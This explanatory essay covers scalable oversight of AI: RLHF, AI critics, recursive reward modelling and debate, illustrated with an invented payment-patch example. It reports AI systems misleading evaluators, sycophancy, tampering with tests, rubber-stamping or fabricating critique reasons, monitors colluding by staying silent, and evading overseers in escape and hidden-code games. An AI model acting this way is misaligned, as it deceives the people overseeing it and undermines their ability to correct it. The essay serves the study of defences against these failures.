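# Recursive evaluation and debate as checks on misleading AI critiques

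## How human feedback and AI critics work

Recursive evaluation and debate are methods from AI safety research that use additional AI models to help a person judge an AI system's work when it is too hard to judge alone. A model that comments on a piece of work to help someone judge it is a *critic*, and its comment is a *critique*. Critiques can mislead, so they need checking too. In recursive evaluation, the person judges a critique with the help of another critic, for as many levels as the task needs. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing verdicts and the person picks the winner.

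Here, an *action* is anything an AI submits for judgement, such as an answer, a summary, a code change, or a step in a plan. The *judge* is the person who decides whether the action is good, although some experiments use a weaker AI model instead.

### Training from human feedback

Developers use human judgement to filter an AI's finished work, and also to train the model through a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a model that can already produce text, typically because it has learned to predict large amounts of writing from the web. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the rest of the process into three steps.

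In the first step, people give feedback on the model's outputs. Often the model produces two replies to the same request and a person marks the better one. Casper and colleagues write the feedback on an example x as y = f(H, x, ε), where H is the person and ε is random noise.

People are too slow and expensive to rate everything a model produces during training, so in the second step developers build a substitute called a *reward model*. It takes an example and returns a number, and developers adjust it until its numbers match the human feedback as closely as possible.

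The third step is reinforcement learning. The model produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure changes the model to raise its expected score, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Developers can then collect fresh feedback and repeat the process.

RLHF became famous with ChatGPT, but it is now only one part of the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it alongside a newer method for tasks whose results can be checked automatically, where the check provides the reward. Human preferences are still used mainly for qualities that are hard to quantify, such as style.

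### Looking good and being good

A person records an impression of an output, a reward model is trained to predict such impressions, and the model is then trained to score well on those predictions. None of these three steps measures whether the output is good, and Lambert calls the resulting reward signal "at best a proxy objective". This does little harm when people's impressions are accurate, but when people repeatedly make the same mistake, training rewards outputs that exploit it.

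Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that researchers trained to grasp an object in a three-dimensional environment, using feedback from people who saw only flat renderings of it. The hand learned to move between the viewers and the object instead of toward the object, because both movements look the same in a flat image.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which likely amplified this behaviour. The update combined several changes, so others may also have contributed. Before launch, some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI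 released the update because small-scale tests suggested that users liked it.

To measure the difference between looking good and being good, researchers need *ground truth*, an independent record of whether an action is good, to compare with people's verdicts. In one experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a model wrote Python programs for algorithm problems. The ground truth was whether a program passed every test for its problem, 34 on average. In training, however, the model's reward depended only on the two simplest tests. The researchers chose that rule because their evaluators, in a pilot study, mostly wrote two or three simple tests of their own and judged programs by the results.

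Ten students with programming experience then judged programs from before and after the training. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Their approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct programs barely changed. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. After training, the programs were less readable and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for, so the remaining flaws were harder to spot.

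The models were small, the evaluators were hurried, and the programming reward only simulated human approval, although it correlated with the evaluators' verdicts nearly as well (0.59) as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). But Wen and colleagues also ran a reading-comprehension task with a reward model fitted to real human preferences, and the error rate rose there too, from 40.8% to 48.2%. An ordinary training setup produced misleading models, though nobody had set out to train one.

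### Scalable oversight

More time and better-trained evaluators would have helped in that study, but they help less as tasks get harder. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers, Leike (2023) described the problem as a graph with two lines: the difficulty of tasks that models can attempt, which rises with AI progress, and the difficulty of tasks that people can reliably evaluate, which does not. He expected RLHF to start failing around the point where the first line passes the second.

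*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to keep human judgement reliable beyond that point. Much of the research concerns training, where mistaken judgements reinforce bad behaviour in the model. The same difficulty arises after training, when the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes.

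### Why checking can be easier than producing

Critics are one approach to scalable oversight, and the case for them is that checking work is often easier than doing it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of software, where confirming a bug is easier than finding one. Someone searching a large program for faults may read for days and miss them. If a critic names the line, supplies an input and describes what goes wrong, the same person can run that input and see whether the critic is right. Leike thinks the principle holds very widely. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and people can choose a smartphone without being able to build one.

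Computer science has a precise version of the idea that checking a solution can be easier than finding one. Take a formula made of yes-or-no variables, such as "(a or not b or c) and (b or not c or d)", but with hundreds of variables and clauses. Finding values that make every clause true may require searching through an enormous number of combinations, and nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Checking a proposed set of values is quick, because a computer only has to go through the clauses one by one. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly, where "quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. Most theorists believe that NP contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it.

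*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses these classes to sort the tasks people might give an AI. It treats the judge as a fast procedure H that returns yes or no.

- If a person can do the task, the AI can learn by imitation. It answers a question q the way the person would, with H(q), and this corresponds to P.
- If a person cannot do the task but can recognise a good result, the AI looks for some x that makes H(q, x) come out as yes. This corresponds to NP, and training from human feedback belongs here. Their example is a robot's backflip, which a viewer can judge without being able to control the robot.
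- Some results are too hard to judge even when they are in plain view, because the flaw is too subtle. For these Irving and colleagues imagine a system trained to point out flaws as well as to give answers.

Irving and colleagues call the comparison only an analogy. A person is not an algorithm with a guaranteed running time, and no theorem about formulas shows that people can recognise a flaw in an economic forecast when a critic points it out.

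Saunders and colleagues concede that for some tasks, probably no helper's work will be simpler to evaluate than the original answer. If someone asks an AI how to solve climate change, the judge may need to settle complex economic questions to check the answer. Those questions may in turn depend on predictions about the effects of climate change, so the help leads back to the original problem.

Researchers now dispute the principle that checking a solution is easier than producing one, even for software, where it seems most likely to hold. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which builds the Qwen language models, argues that for AI coding agents, producing a sophisticated solution has become easy and reliably verifying it is now harder. Tests capture only part of what a user wanted, and users often can't say what they wanted until they see a program that gets it wrong. The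 team also found that stronger models look for shortcuts, such as retrieving an existing solution or tampering with the tests.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that writing a correct change often takes a broad search, whereas showing that a change is wrong may take only a few well-aimed checks. In their tests, OpenAI's automated code reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs using a small fraction of the computation that went into writing the code. The test set included only bugs that people had already confirmed, so the tests could not measure what both the people and the reviewer had missed.

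The two groups mostly measure different things. The Qwen Team asks whether anyone can establish that a program does everything its user intended. A judge with a critic only has to decide whether a particular complaint is right, which can be easy even when verifying the whole program is hopeless. A person can therefore confirm a reported bug without being any closer to knowing that no others remain.

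Checking a critique takes effort. Trębacz and colleagues want their reviewer to comment only when the expected benefit of a correct warning exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected harm from a false alarm.

### Producing, detecting and explaining

Saunders and colleagues distinguish three easily confused abilities: producing an action, telling whether an action contains a flaw, and stating the flaw in words so that a person can verify it. The second requires only a yes or no answer. A critic that can tell a bad action from a good one but can't state the flaw is not much use to a judge.

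In one example, a follower of "king Steve" narrates a short story. Asked to summarise the setting, the model described a medieval kingdom. A judge told only that the answer was flawed would have had to reread the story and guess why. The written critique pointed out that the setting is a video game, which a reader can confirm from the last line, where Minecraft is named.

People can also make a correct judgement without being able to explain it. Almost anyone can tell a photo of a cat from one of a dog, but few could explain why a particular cat is not a dog. A model might correctly label a summary "flawed" because it recognises a careless author's writing style, without having located any error. The judge would then have nothing to check. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a summary of the same research, therefore discusses whether a model that correctly predicts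 a flaw can also produce a concrete critique that people understand.

A critic might occasionally explain a flaw that a trained detector would miss. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security hole that no human expert knows about. Human labels of "secure" and "insecure" would not reflect it, so a detector trained on those labels would miss it. A critic trained to produce criticisms that people can verify might still describe the hole, and an expert could then confirm it. The researchers call this discussion highly speculative.

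### Where ground truth comes from

To test whether critics help judges, Leike wants tasks that are real, are too difficult for people to evaluate unaided, and have ground truth. The last two requirements are hard to meet together, because if nobody can evaluate an answer, it is unclear who could supply the correct verdict.

Leike gets around this by having someone introduce a subtle flaw into a real response, so that the researchers know which version is worse and why. Each judge then sees only one version, with or without AI help, and the researchers count how often judges find the planted flaw. An audience member worried that a planted flaw may carry traces of having been planted, and Leike agreed that this could be difficult to avoid. A second option is to give non-expert judges questions that experts can answer, but this works only within the limits of the experts' knowledge.

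### The example of the payment patch

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example. A company runs a payment service that sometimes charges customers twice. When a customer's connection drops during a purchase, the app sends the payment request again, and the service treats it as a new purchase. An AI agent proposes a patch (a change to the existing code) that gives every purchase its own identifier. The service then ignores any request whose identifier matches a purchase it has already charged.

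A manager must approve or reject the patch. She understands what the service is for and what a double charge costs the company, but she cannot read all the code the patch touches. Her position is now common. Trębacz and colleagues write that AI systems already produce code faster than people can thoroughly review it, and by October 2025 OpenAI's AI reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company.

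The ground truth in this case is that the patch does fix the fault. The manager does not know that.

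## Why a convincing critique does not show that an action is good

A critic who objects to an action claims that it has a flaw, and a single example is enough to prove that. If the critic writes that the payment patch fails when a phone loses its signal during a purchase, the manager can ask an engineer to cut the signal on a test phone and count the charges. But a critic who praises the patch implies that it has no serious flaws. The critic can point to a test that passed or a line of code that works correctly, but each rules out only one way the patch could fail.

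The formulas of yes-or-no variables described earlier show the same imbalance. If someone claims that a formula has no solution, a single set of values that satisfies the formula refutes them, and it is quick to check. If the claim is true, nobody knows a general way to prove it that is as quick to check.

There are exceptions. If a program accepts only ten inputs, an engineer can confirm the praise completely by trying all ten. Some objections, such as a warning that the patch will make the code harder to maintain, are predictions that nobody can test today. A real flaw can also be trivial, so after confirming an objection, the judge still has to decide how much it matters. Saunders and colleagues report that some of the flaws people found with their AI critic's help were unimportant or nit-picky.

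### Four cases

An action can be good or bad, and a critic can argue for or against it. A second version of the patch, which does not work, helps illustrate all four combinations. In this version, the app creates a new identifier every time it sends a request, so the service does not recognize a repeated request as a repeat, and the customer still pays twice.

Suppose the critic objects to the bad version and names this flaw. The manager doesn't need to read the code, because an engineer can trigger a repeated request and look at the result. But the critic could instead object for an invented reason, such as that the patch stores card numbers without encryption. The manager would be right to reject the patch, but the agent would then try to fix a problem that doesn't exist and leave the double charge in place.

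The critic can praise the bad version by truthfully writing that payment requests now carry identifiers, which sounds like what the manager asked for. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) saw a similar failure in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* when they asked a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to criticise solutions to mathematics problems. The model often engaged in what they call "rubber-stamping", approving incorrect steps without understanding the mathematics.

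In the third case the critic objects to the good version. It might claim that two customers who pay at the same moment could receive the same identifier, so the service would ignore the second payment. This is false, because the identifiers are long random numbers. But the objection is specific and describes a mechanism, just like the true objection to the bad version. Saunders and colleagues concede in their research on summaries that people may be unable to tell a misleading critique of a good output from a good critique of a poor one.

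In part of their experiment, the researchers could get around this problem in a way the manager cannot. The people who wrote deliberately flawed summaries also recorded the flaws they had planted, and later judged the objections that other participants raised. They considered 73% of the objections valid when participants worked alone and 71% when participants had AI help, so they judged more than a quarter invalid either way.

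### Misleading praise of a good action

In the remaining case, the critic praises the good patch and the manager is right to approve it. The critique can still mislead her if it also says that engineers have tested the patch under heavy load when nobody has.

The manager installs the patch the evening before a sale that brings twenty times the usual traffic. For each payment, the patch searches a list of past purchases, and at that volume the search is too slow. Payments time out and customers give up. The manager was right that the patch fixes the double charges, and it would have worked on an ordinary day, but she misjudged the conditions in which it would run. If she had known about the missing test, she could have waited until after the sale or asked for the test first.

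The false sentence also makes comparisons less reliable. Suppose another agent proposes a different patch that also stops the double charges, and engineers did test this one under heavy load. The test is a good reason to prefer that patch, but the manager believes both patches passed it, so she chooses for some other reason, perhaps the clearer description. When people compare replies for RLHF, the reward model is trained on such mistakes, so it can learn the wrong preference even when both replies deserve approval.

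The critic's training can also make false sentences in its critiques more likely. If the developer rewards the critic whenever the manager approves, or even whenever she reaches the correct verdict, a critique with a false sentence in it can still earn full reward. The claim about load testing would be just as persuasive if the patch were bad.

If the manager only has to approve or reject this patch, and it will run in the same conditions whatever she believes, the false sentence does no harm. But she will judge other patches with the same critic, and if she approves whatever it describes attractively, she will be right only when the patch happens to be good. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a statement of Google DeepMind's safety strategy, calls this risk "over-reliance". A person who receives an answer with a persuasive explanation might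 always defer to the AI, in which case involving a person has little benefit.

### What an approval is worth

To see how much the manager learns from praise, suppose that agents submit 100 patches, of which 70 are good. Before she reads any critique, a given patch has a 70% chance of being good (the *prior*). The critic praises every patch, and the manager approves a patch when the praise convinces her.

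Write p for the prior, a for the share of good patches she approves and b for the share of bad patches she approves. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an approved patch is good is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

| | Good patches approved (of 70) | Bad patches approved (of 30) | Chance that an approved patch is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise convinces her for 90% of good and 60% of bad patches | 63 | 18 | 78% |
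| Praise convinces her for 90% of both | 63 | 27 | 70% |
| After a check on the critique, she accepts 80% of good and 30% of bad patches | 56 | 9 | 86% |

For a given prior, the result depends only on the ratio of a to b. When praise persuades the manager equally often for good and bad patches, the ratio is 1, and the chance that an approved patch is good stays at 70%, the same as if the manager had approved patches at random.

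She would have trouble noticing. As the critic becomes more persuasive about bad patches, approvals rise from 81 to 90, and a company that tracked only approvals would conclude that its patches were improving. Much the same happened in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment.

The check in the last row could be an engineer who looks for records of the load test, or a second AI that searches the critique for false statements. The check halves the number of bad patches approved, from 18 to 9, though about one approved patch in seven is still bad. The manager also rejects seven good patches that she would otherwise have approved. Leaving aside the resources it uses, the check is worth using if approving a bad patch does more than seven ninths (about 78%) as much harm as rejecting a good one. A company that keeps charging customers twice would probably accept that trade, but someone choosing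 between two wordings of an email might not.

The table counts only verdicts. The good patch with the false sentence about load testing appears in it as a success.

### Letting the critic only object

The simplest remedy would be to forbid praise, since objections are easier to check. The critic would name a flaw or stay silent.

Silence then has the same effect as praise. If the critic is silent about 90% of good patches and 60% of bad ones, its silence raises the chance that a patch is good from 70% to 78%, as praise did in the first row of the table. The effect can be worse during training. In a discussion they label highly speculative, Saunders and colleagues consider a model that can produce outputs with flaws its critic cannot explain. People then have no reason to mark those outputs down, so training does not discourage them, and the model drifts towards outputs that look good but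 aren't.

A critic's failure to find flaws can be more informative if the developer asks for criticism many times. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes mathematical proofs and checks them for errors. On the hardest competition problems, the system stops early only if a proof passes all 64 checks, which the researchers treat as a sign of high confidence.

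Suppose five critics examine each patch independently, each with the invented rates above. All five raise no objection to about 59% of good patches and only 8% of bad ones, so when none of them objects, the chance that the patch is good rises to about 95%. But at least one critic raises a false objection to the other 41% of good patches. If the manager rejects every patch that draws an objection, she loses those good patches. Otherwise, she needs a way to tell which objections are true. The calculation also overstates the benefit, because five copies of one model are likely to miss the same flaws.

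Critics can raise false objections because of how developers set them up. Saunders and colleagues made their model write an objection to every answer, including perfect ones. They relied on two scores, one estimating whether the answer had a flaw and the other whether the objection was helpful. Without scores like these, a judge who trusted every objection would reject every answer.

Shah and colleagues raise a more worrying explanation for silence. An AI that watches another AI might itself be misaligned (pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and choose not to report bad behaviour. They suggest testing for this by constructing examples of bad behaviour and checking that the watching AI flags them. The examples have to look real, since an AI that can recognise a test could report the planted examples and stay silent about real ones. They also note that even if the watching AI sometimes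 colludes, reporting a bad behaviour half the time is probably enough for developers to train the behaviour out or catch it in use.

### Training the critic on human ratings

Another remedy is to have people rate critiques and train the critic to write the kind they rate highly. This should help with objections that raters can check for themselves. It helps less with the sentence about load testing, because a rater who doesn't know whether the test took place can't judge that sentence any better than the manager can.

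Critiques may not even be generally easier to rate than the work they discuss. In summarization experiments by Saunders and colleagues, people who compared two critiques agreed about which was more helpful around 75% of the time, no more often than people who compared two answers. This result is not evidence that people judged critiques more reliably than answers, though agreement is an imperfect measure of reliability. People can agree on a mistake, and two critiques may be closer in quality than two answers.

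Their critic also learned by imitating critiques that people had written, so it was unlikely to produce one that no person would have written. Reinforcement learning removes that limit because it rewards whatever the raters like. Shah and colleagues list several human biases that could shape such ratings, including a tendency to agree and a possible preference for longer responses. Raters who are tired or can't properly assess the content may treat length as a sign of quality.

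Developers can also judge a critic by whether its comments lead to better answers. In *Critique-RL* (2025), one model answers a question, a critic comments on the answer, and the first model revises it. As training went on, the critic's comments became more helpful, but its ability to tell good answers from bad ones improved too little, and in some cases training collapsed. The researchers report that their two-stage method fixes these problems. The manager therefore cannot assume that a critic whose advice improves bad patches can also recognise a good one.

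### Using ground truth

Where ground truth exists, a developer can use it and may not need a critic. Shah and colleagues write that if a program can check whether an AI did the right thing, the developer can use the result directly as the training reward.

Such programs make mistakes too. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) examines the automatic checkers that compare a model's answer with a reference answer during training. When a checker rejects a correct answer, training penalises the model for giving it. The paper cites recent research in which rule-based checkers fail because they read answers too rigidly, while AI judges fail because the models in training learn to exploit them. These errors are systematic, so more data doesn't average them out, and their pattern can determine whether training only stalls or collapses.

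Ground truth on easy problems can also help train critics for harder ones. Tang and colleagues showed their model a correct solution before it criticised another solution to the same problem. They kept a critique only if its proposed correction was found to be valid, then trained the model to write critiques without seeing a correct solution. The share of deliberately wrong solutions that the model successfully criticised and corrected rose from 39.7% to 50.0%.

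That is a real gain, but the critic still failed on half the wrong solutions, and the method gets weaker as problems get harder. The filter kept 91.8% of the examples from one set of elementary problems but only 27.1% of those from mathematics olympiads, so training examples are scarcest for the problems where people most need help. One purpose of the filter was to remove critiques in which the model approved every step, then rejected the final answer because it didn't match the reference, and so reached the right verdict without finding the error.

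The manager has no reference solution. Months of payment records may eventually show whether the patch worked, but she has to decide now.

### Checking the critique itself

Even a perfect record of which actions are good leaves part of the critique unchecked, as Shao and colleagues discovered while training their proof checker. Experts had scored a set of proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, or 0 for fundamentally flawed. The checker wrote an analysis of each proof, listed any problems and gave a score of its own. Its reward for the score was

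1 − |s′ − s|,

where s is the experts' score and s′ is the checker's. Nothing in this reward depended on the listed problems. Given a flawed proof, the checker could predict the right score, invent errors to justify it and still earn full reward. The false sentence about load testing exploits the same gap: the verdict is right, and nobody looks at the reasons.

The researchers closed the gap by training a second model, the *meta-verifier*, on experts' ratings of the checker's analyses. The meta-verifier judges whether the problems an analysis describes exist and whether they justify the score. The checker's new reward multiplied three numbers: one for using the required format, one for the accuracy of the score, and the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis. An analysis that the meta-verifier rates at 0 therefore gets no reward, even if its score is right.

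The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. A test that measured only verdicts would not have shown this improvement. But the quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, which had also supplied the reward, so some of the gain may reflect a checker that learned to get high ratings from the meta-verifier. In favour of the method, the team later used the two layers together to label new proofs without human help, and reports that those labels aligned well with expert judgement.

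Shao and colleagues' labelling procedure also deals with the many false objections that repeated criticism produces. The checker analyses each proof several times, and whenever an analysis reports a problem, several runs of the meta-verifier vote on whether the problem is real. A proof receives a low score only if the votes confirm enough of these analyses. They argue that this works because reviewing a reported problem is easier than finding one.

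Other teams building AI models for mathematics have adopted similar checks. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a meta-verifier compares an AI's critique of a proof with expert notes. It awards 1 for an exact match, 0.75 for a basic match, 0.5 for a poor match and 0 for the wrong verdict, so a critic with the right verdict but poor reasons still gets half the full reward. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) uses critiques of critiques only to produce training examples, not when the finished system solves problems. *ScalePRM* (2025) applies the idea where there is no ground truth. A model rereads an earlier check step by step, looks for missed errors and for correct steps marked as wrong, and merges its corrections into the original check.

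All of this evidence comes from mathematics, where experts can usually agree on whether a step is valid. Whether a patch is safe to install before a sale is less clear-cut, and the person judging it may not be an expert.

### Google DeepMind's route from critique to debate

Shah and colleagues argue more broadly for giving human overseers AI help, which they call *amplified oversight*. The goal is for a person's feedback on an AI's output to be as good as it would be if that person understood all the reasons behind the output and had unlimited ability to reflect on it. They expect an AI more capable than its overseers to act for reasons the overseers would not understand by default, so they want to use the AI itself to reveal those reasons.

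One example is an AI that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that one does what the client wanted. A second AI, trained to find flaws, could point to a few lines, and a person could quickly judge whether they are a problem. The example depends on objections being easy to check. If the second AI reported that the contract was sound, the lawyers would still have to read thousands of pages to confirm it.

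Shah and colleagues describe AI critiques as a help to human raters, but note that raters may find it hard to tell whether a critique is accurate. They propose using more AI assistance to critique the critique, and they call debate the natural extension of that idea.

The first half of that reasoning, that a critique needs its own check if the judge can't assess it, matches the argument from misleading praise. The second half needs more support than the word "natural". A second critic could share the first one's blind spots, or it could earn its reward in the same way and have no reason to expose a pleasing falsehood. Debate at least gives the second AI an incentive to attack what the first one says. The paper concentrates on debate mainly for practical reasons. Researchers can study its theoretical properties before superhuman AI exists, and they can already test parts of it with language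 models.

Shah and colleagues also describe ways the approach could fail. An AI may act on statistical patterns that nobody, including a critic, can put into words. People may be biased even about the simple questions they answer at the end of the process. Shah and colleagues warn that an AI left to explain its own outputs might offer convincing explanations in bad faith. Debate is supposed to guard against this, but they accept that it will fail if an honest debater cannot answer bad-faith arguments efficiently.

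## How recursive evaluation and debate check the critic

Recursive evaluation and debate both set another AI to check the critic, but they train and reward it differently.

### Training assistants level by level

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed *recursive reward modelling*, a training scheme that repeats the RLHF process, with an AI helping people give their feedback after the first round.

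1. People judge the work of a first model, A₁, on tasks they can evaluate alone, and A₁ trains on that feedback.
2. People judge the work of a second model, A₂, on harder tasks. They couldn't do this alone, so A₁ assists them.
3. A₂ then helps people judge A₃, and so on for as many levels as the work needs.

Besides writing critiques, an assistant can summarise long material, look up background or work through a sub-problem the person hands over. Leike and colleagues use the example of training a model to write fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every piece of feedback would take far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the prose. Most educated people could do these jobs, so people can train the assistants with ordinary feedback.

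The scheme works only if each assistant's job is simpler and narrower than the job of the model it helps to judge. This assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues note that a yes-or-no answer can be as hard to check as to work out. They argue that the assumption holds again if the user also wants an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. But the false sentence about load testing was part of an explanation, and it is easy to misjudge.

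People must also divide up the evaluation so that it covers everything that matters. If nobody evaluates the novel's ending, the model can write any ending. Leike and colleagues suggest having one assistant propose a list of things to evaluate while another looks for omissions.

Leike and colleagues compare the arrangement to a company in which managers evaluate only the people who report to them, all the way up to the chief executive. With each added level, the human evaluator does a smaller share of the evaluation and depends more on the assistants. They present all this as a research direction with no guarantee of success.

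### Knowing which level a task is on

In his 2023 talk, Leike numbered the levels by how much help the judge needs. People can evaluate level-one tasks, such as deciding whether a clearly reported bug is real, without help. Writing an entire program is a level-two task, because people need an assistant that finds bugs to evaluate the program but can check the assistant's reports themselves. To evaluate a level-three task, people need an assistant whose own task is level two.

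The judge has to work out a task's level herself. To prove that a bug exists, an assistant may have to write a complicated test case, which may also contain bugs. Judging the report is then a level-two task, and the judge needs another assistant to check the test. If she doesn't notice this, she will rely on her own reading of a test she can't evaluate alone.

But Leike worried that a capable model would understand the levels much better than the people training it do. It could recognise a level-four task when people can only judge level three, and then do anything. He said he didn't know how people would determine a task's level, though he pictured them evaluating the assistants themselves some of the time. Without a way to determine the level, the judge doesn't know when to trust the assistant.

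He was more hopeful about what people could do with only two levels. He most wants AI to research how to make AI systems do what people intend. With two levels, people could get research free of any flaw they could confirm if an assistant pointed it out. The research could still have other flaws, but so can research that passes human peer review.

Another problem remains even if everyone knows the level. In the 2023 interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan asked what would happen if people accidentally trained the first critic to write "pseudo-critiques", which sound good but don't identify real problems. With that critic's help, people would become better at selecting critiques that sound good, and they would train the next critic to the same standard. The judgments at each level would match those at the level below, but all of them would be wrong. Leike accepted the concern and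 proposed measuring the problem by deliberately training a deceptive model and checking whether the oversight detects it.

### How errors build up

Leike and colleagues left open whether one assistant's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next. Suppose that the final verdict is reliable only if every level is right, and that each level is right with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that all n levels are right is then rⁿ. If r is 95%, that chance is about 86% for three levels and 77% for five. To reach 95% over five levels, each level would need to be right about 99% of the time.

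Levels that train on each other's judgements probably don't fail independently. Even so, if each of five levels is wrong 5% of the time, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 25%, so the chance that all five are right is between 75% and 95%. It reaches 95% only if every level fails on exactly the same tasks. That is higher than independent levels would give, but it also means that no level ever catches another's mistake.

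A level can fail because the check is poor or because the person carries out a good check badly. The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, which concerns a person questioning a single model, use separate limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out incorrectly. A better assistant may reduce the first kind of error without reducing the second.

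The calculation also assumes that no later level repairs an earlier mistake. Leike and colleagues hope that groups of assistants, or assistants trained to look for such mistakes, could make errors shrink instead of grow. They argue that if errors stay within bounds, one could reason about the levels as in a proof by induction: the first assistant is trustworthy, and each trustworthy assistant produces a trustworthy successor. A step that works 95% of the time isn't reliable enough for that argument, because the 5% chance of failure recurs at every level.

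Using fewer levels isn't necessarily safer, since each assistant then has to help judge a model much more capable than itself. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, study this trade-off by treating each level as a game between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to evade it. They borrow the Elo ratings used in chess, where the chance of winning depends on the difference between the players' ratings. If the overseer's rating is G and the stronger system's is S, the overseer wins with probability

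1 / (1 + 10^((S − G)/400)).

The chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each level.

Suppose people want to oversee a system 400 points more capable than their best trusted model. Suppose also that overseeing is easier than evading, so an overseer has a 400-point advantage against a system of equal ability, and that skill at both roles rises point for point with ability. Overseeing the strong system directly then succeeds 50% of the time. With one intermediate model, each of the two steps succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. Three steps give 56% and four give 52%, so two steps work best. Adding steps doesn't help when evading is as easy as overseeing. Without the 400-point advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%.

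Engels and colleagues fitted such ratings to games between language models and estimated the chance of success for a gap of 400 points in general ability. The estimate was 51.7% for debate, with the weaker model as judge, and between 9% and 14% for the other three games, which involved spotting a liar in the party game Mafia, finding malicious code hidden in a program, and preventing an AI's escape in a simulated scenario. Even debate would fail about half the time at that gap, which is far short of the safety standards the researchers cite for aircraft and nuclear reactors.

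### The rules of debate

Irving and colleagues call the two debaters Alice and Bob. In its simplest form, their game works as follows.

1. Alice and Bob receive the same question.
2. Each of them states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A person reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, and training makes each debater more likely to win.

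The debate is *zero-sum*, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues suggest instructing the judge to reward whoever said "the most useful true thing". Many later experiments require the debaters to defend opposing answers, but the original rules allow both to give the same one. Debate is mainly for training, and afterward the system can state its answer without debating.

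Debate depends on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that's true, a debater who lies will tend to lose to an honest opponent of similar strength. Irving and colleagues hope that training will then approach a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone, and that both will then tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They don't claim to have proved this for human judges. Whether lying is harder depends on the judge and the question, so only experiments can settle it.

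The debaters must be about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Developers can arrange this by having a model debate a copy of itself. Going first might still be an advantage, so they can also run each debate twice, switching who goes first.

### Why one line of argument can be enough

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply that would change the judge's mind, Bob wins.

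The judge hasn't heard about Bali's beaches, Alaska's summers or the price of flights. A complete account would be a tree with a branch for every possible point, further branches for every reply, and so on. If each statement allowed ten replies, six turns would produce a million possible debates, and the judge reads only one of them.

This single debate can represent the whole tree because each debater chooses the branch most likely to win. Alice raised the passport because it was her strongest objection to Bali. If Bob can answer it, her weaker objections would have failed too. This reasoning assumes that both play perfectly. If Alice overlooked a cyclone warning, the judge will never hear about it, and Bob's victory doesn't prove that Bali is the best choice.

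The rules have to keep the debate on a single branch. If Alice gives up on Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she loses, even if Hawaii is a good choice, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. A debater can also win by refuting just one of the opponent's arguments. Human debating competitions penalise speakers who leave arguments unanswered, which encourages speakers to make many weak points. Irving and colleagues want to discourage this, so a debater who makes ten points and gets one wrong can lose on that one.

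This penalizes arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence, any one of which could be wrong. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak one only if the debater overstated their confidence in it. A debater may also argue that the question can't be answered with confidence. The judge should reward this argument when the debater shows why, since otherwise debaters would answer hard questions with confident guesses.

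### One critic, two critics and the formulas behind them

The same mathematics describes both protocols and shows when a judge needs more than one critic. As before, q is the question or request, and H is the fast yes-or-no procedure that represents the judge. The symbol ∃ means "there is", and ∀ means "for all".

- H(q): the judge answers the question alone.
- ∃x H(q, x): there is an action x that the judge approves.
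- ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y): there is an action x that the judge approves whatever objection y a critic makes.

For the payment patch, q is the request to stop the double charges, x is a patch and y is an objection. H(q, x, y) is yes if the manager still approves the patch after considering the objection.

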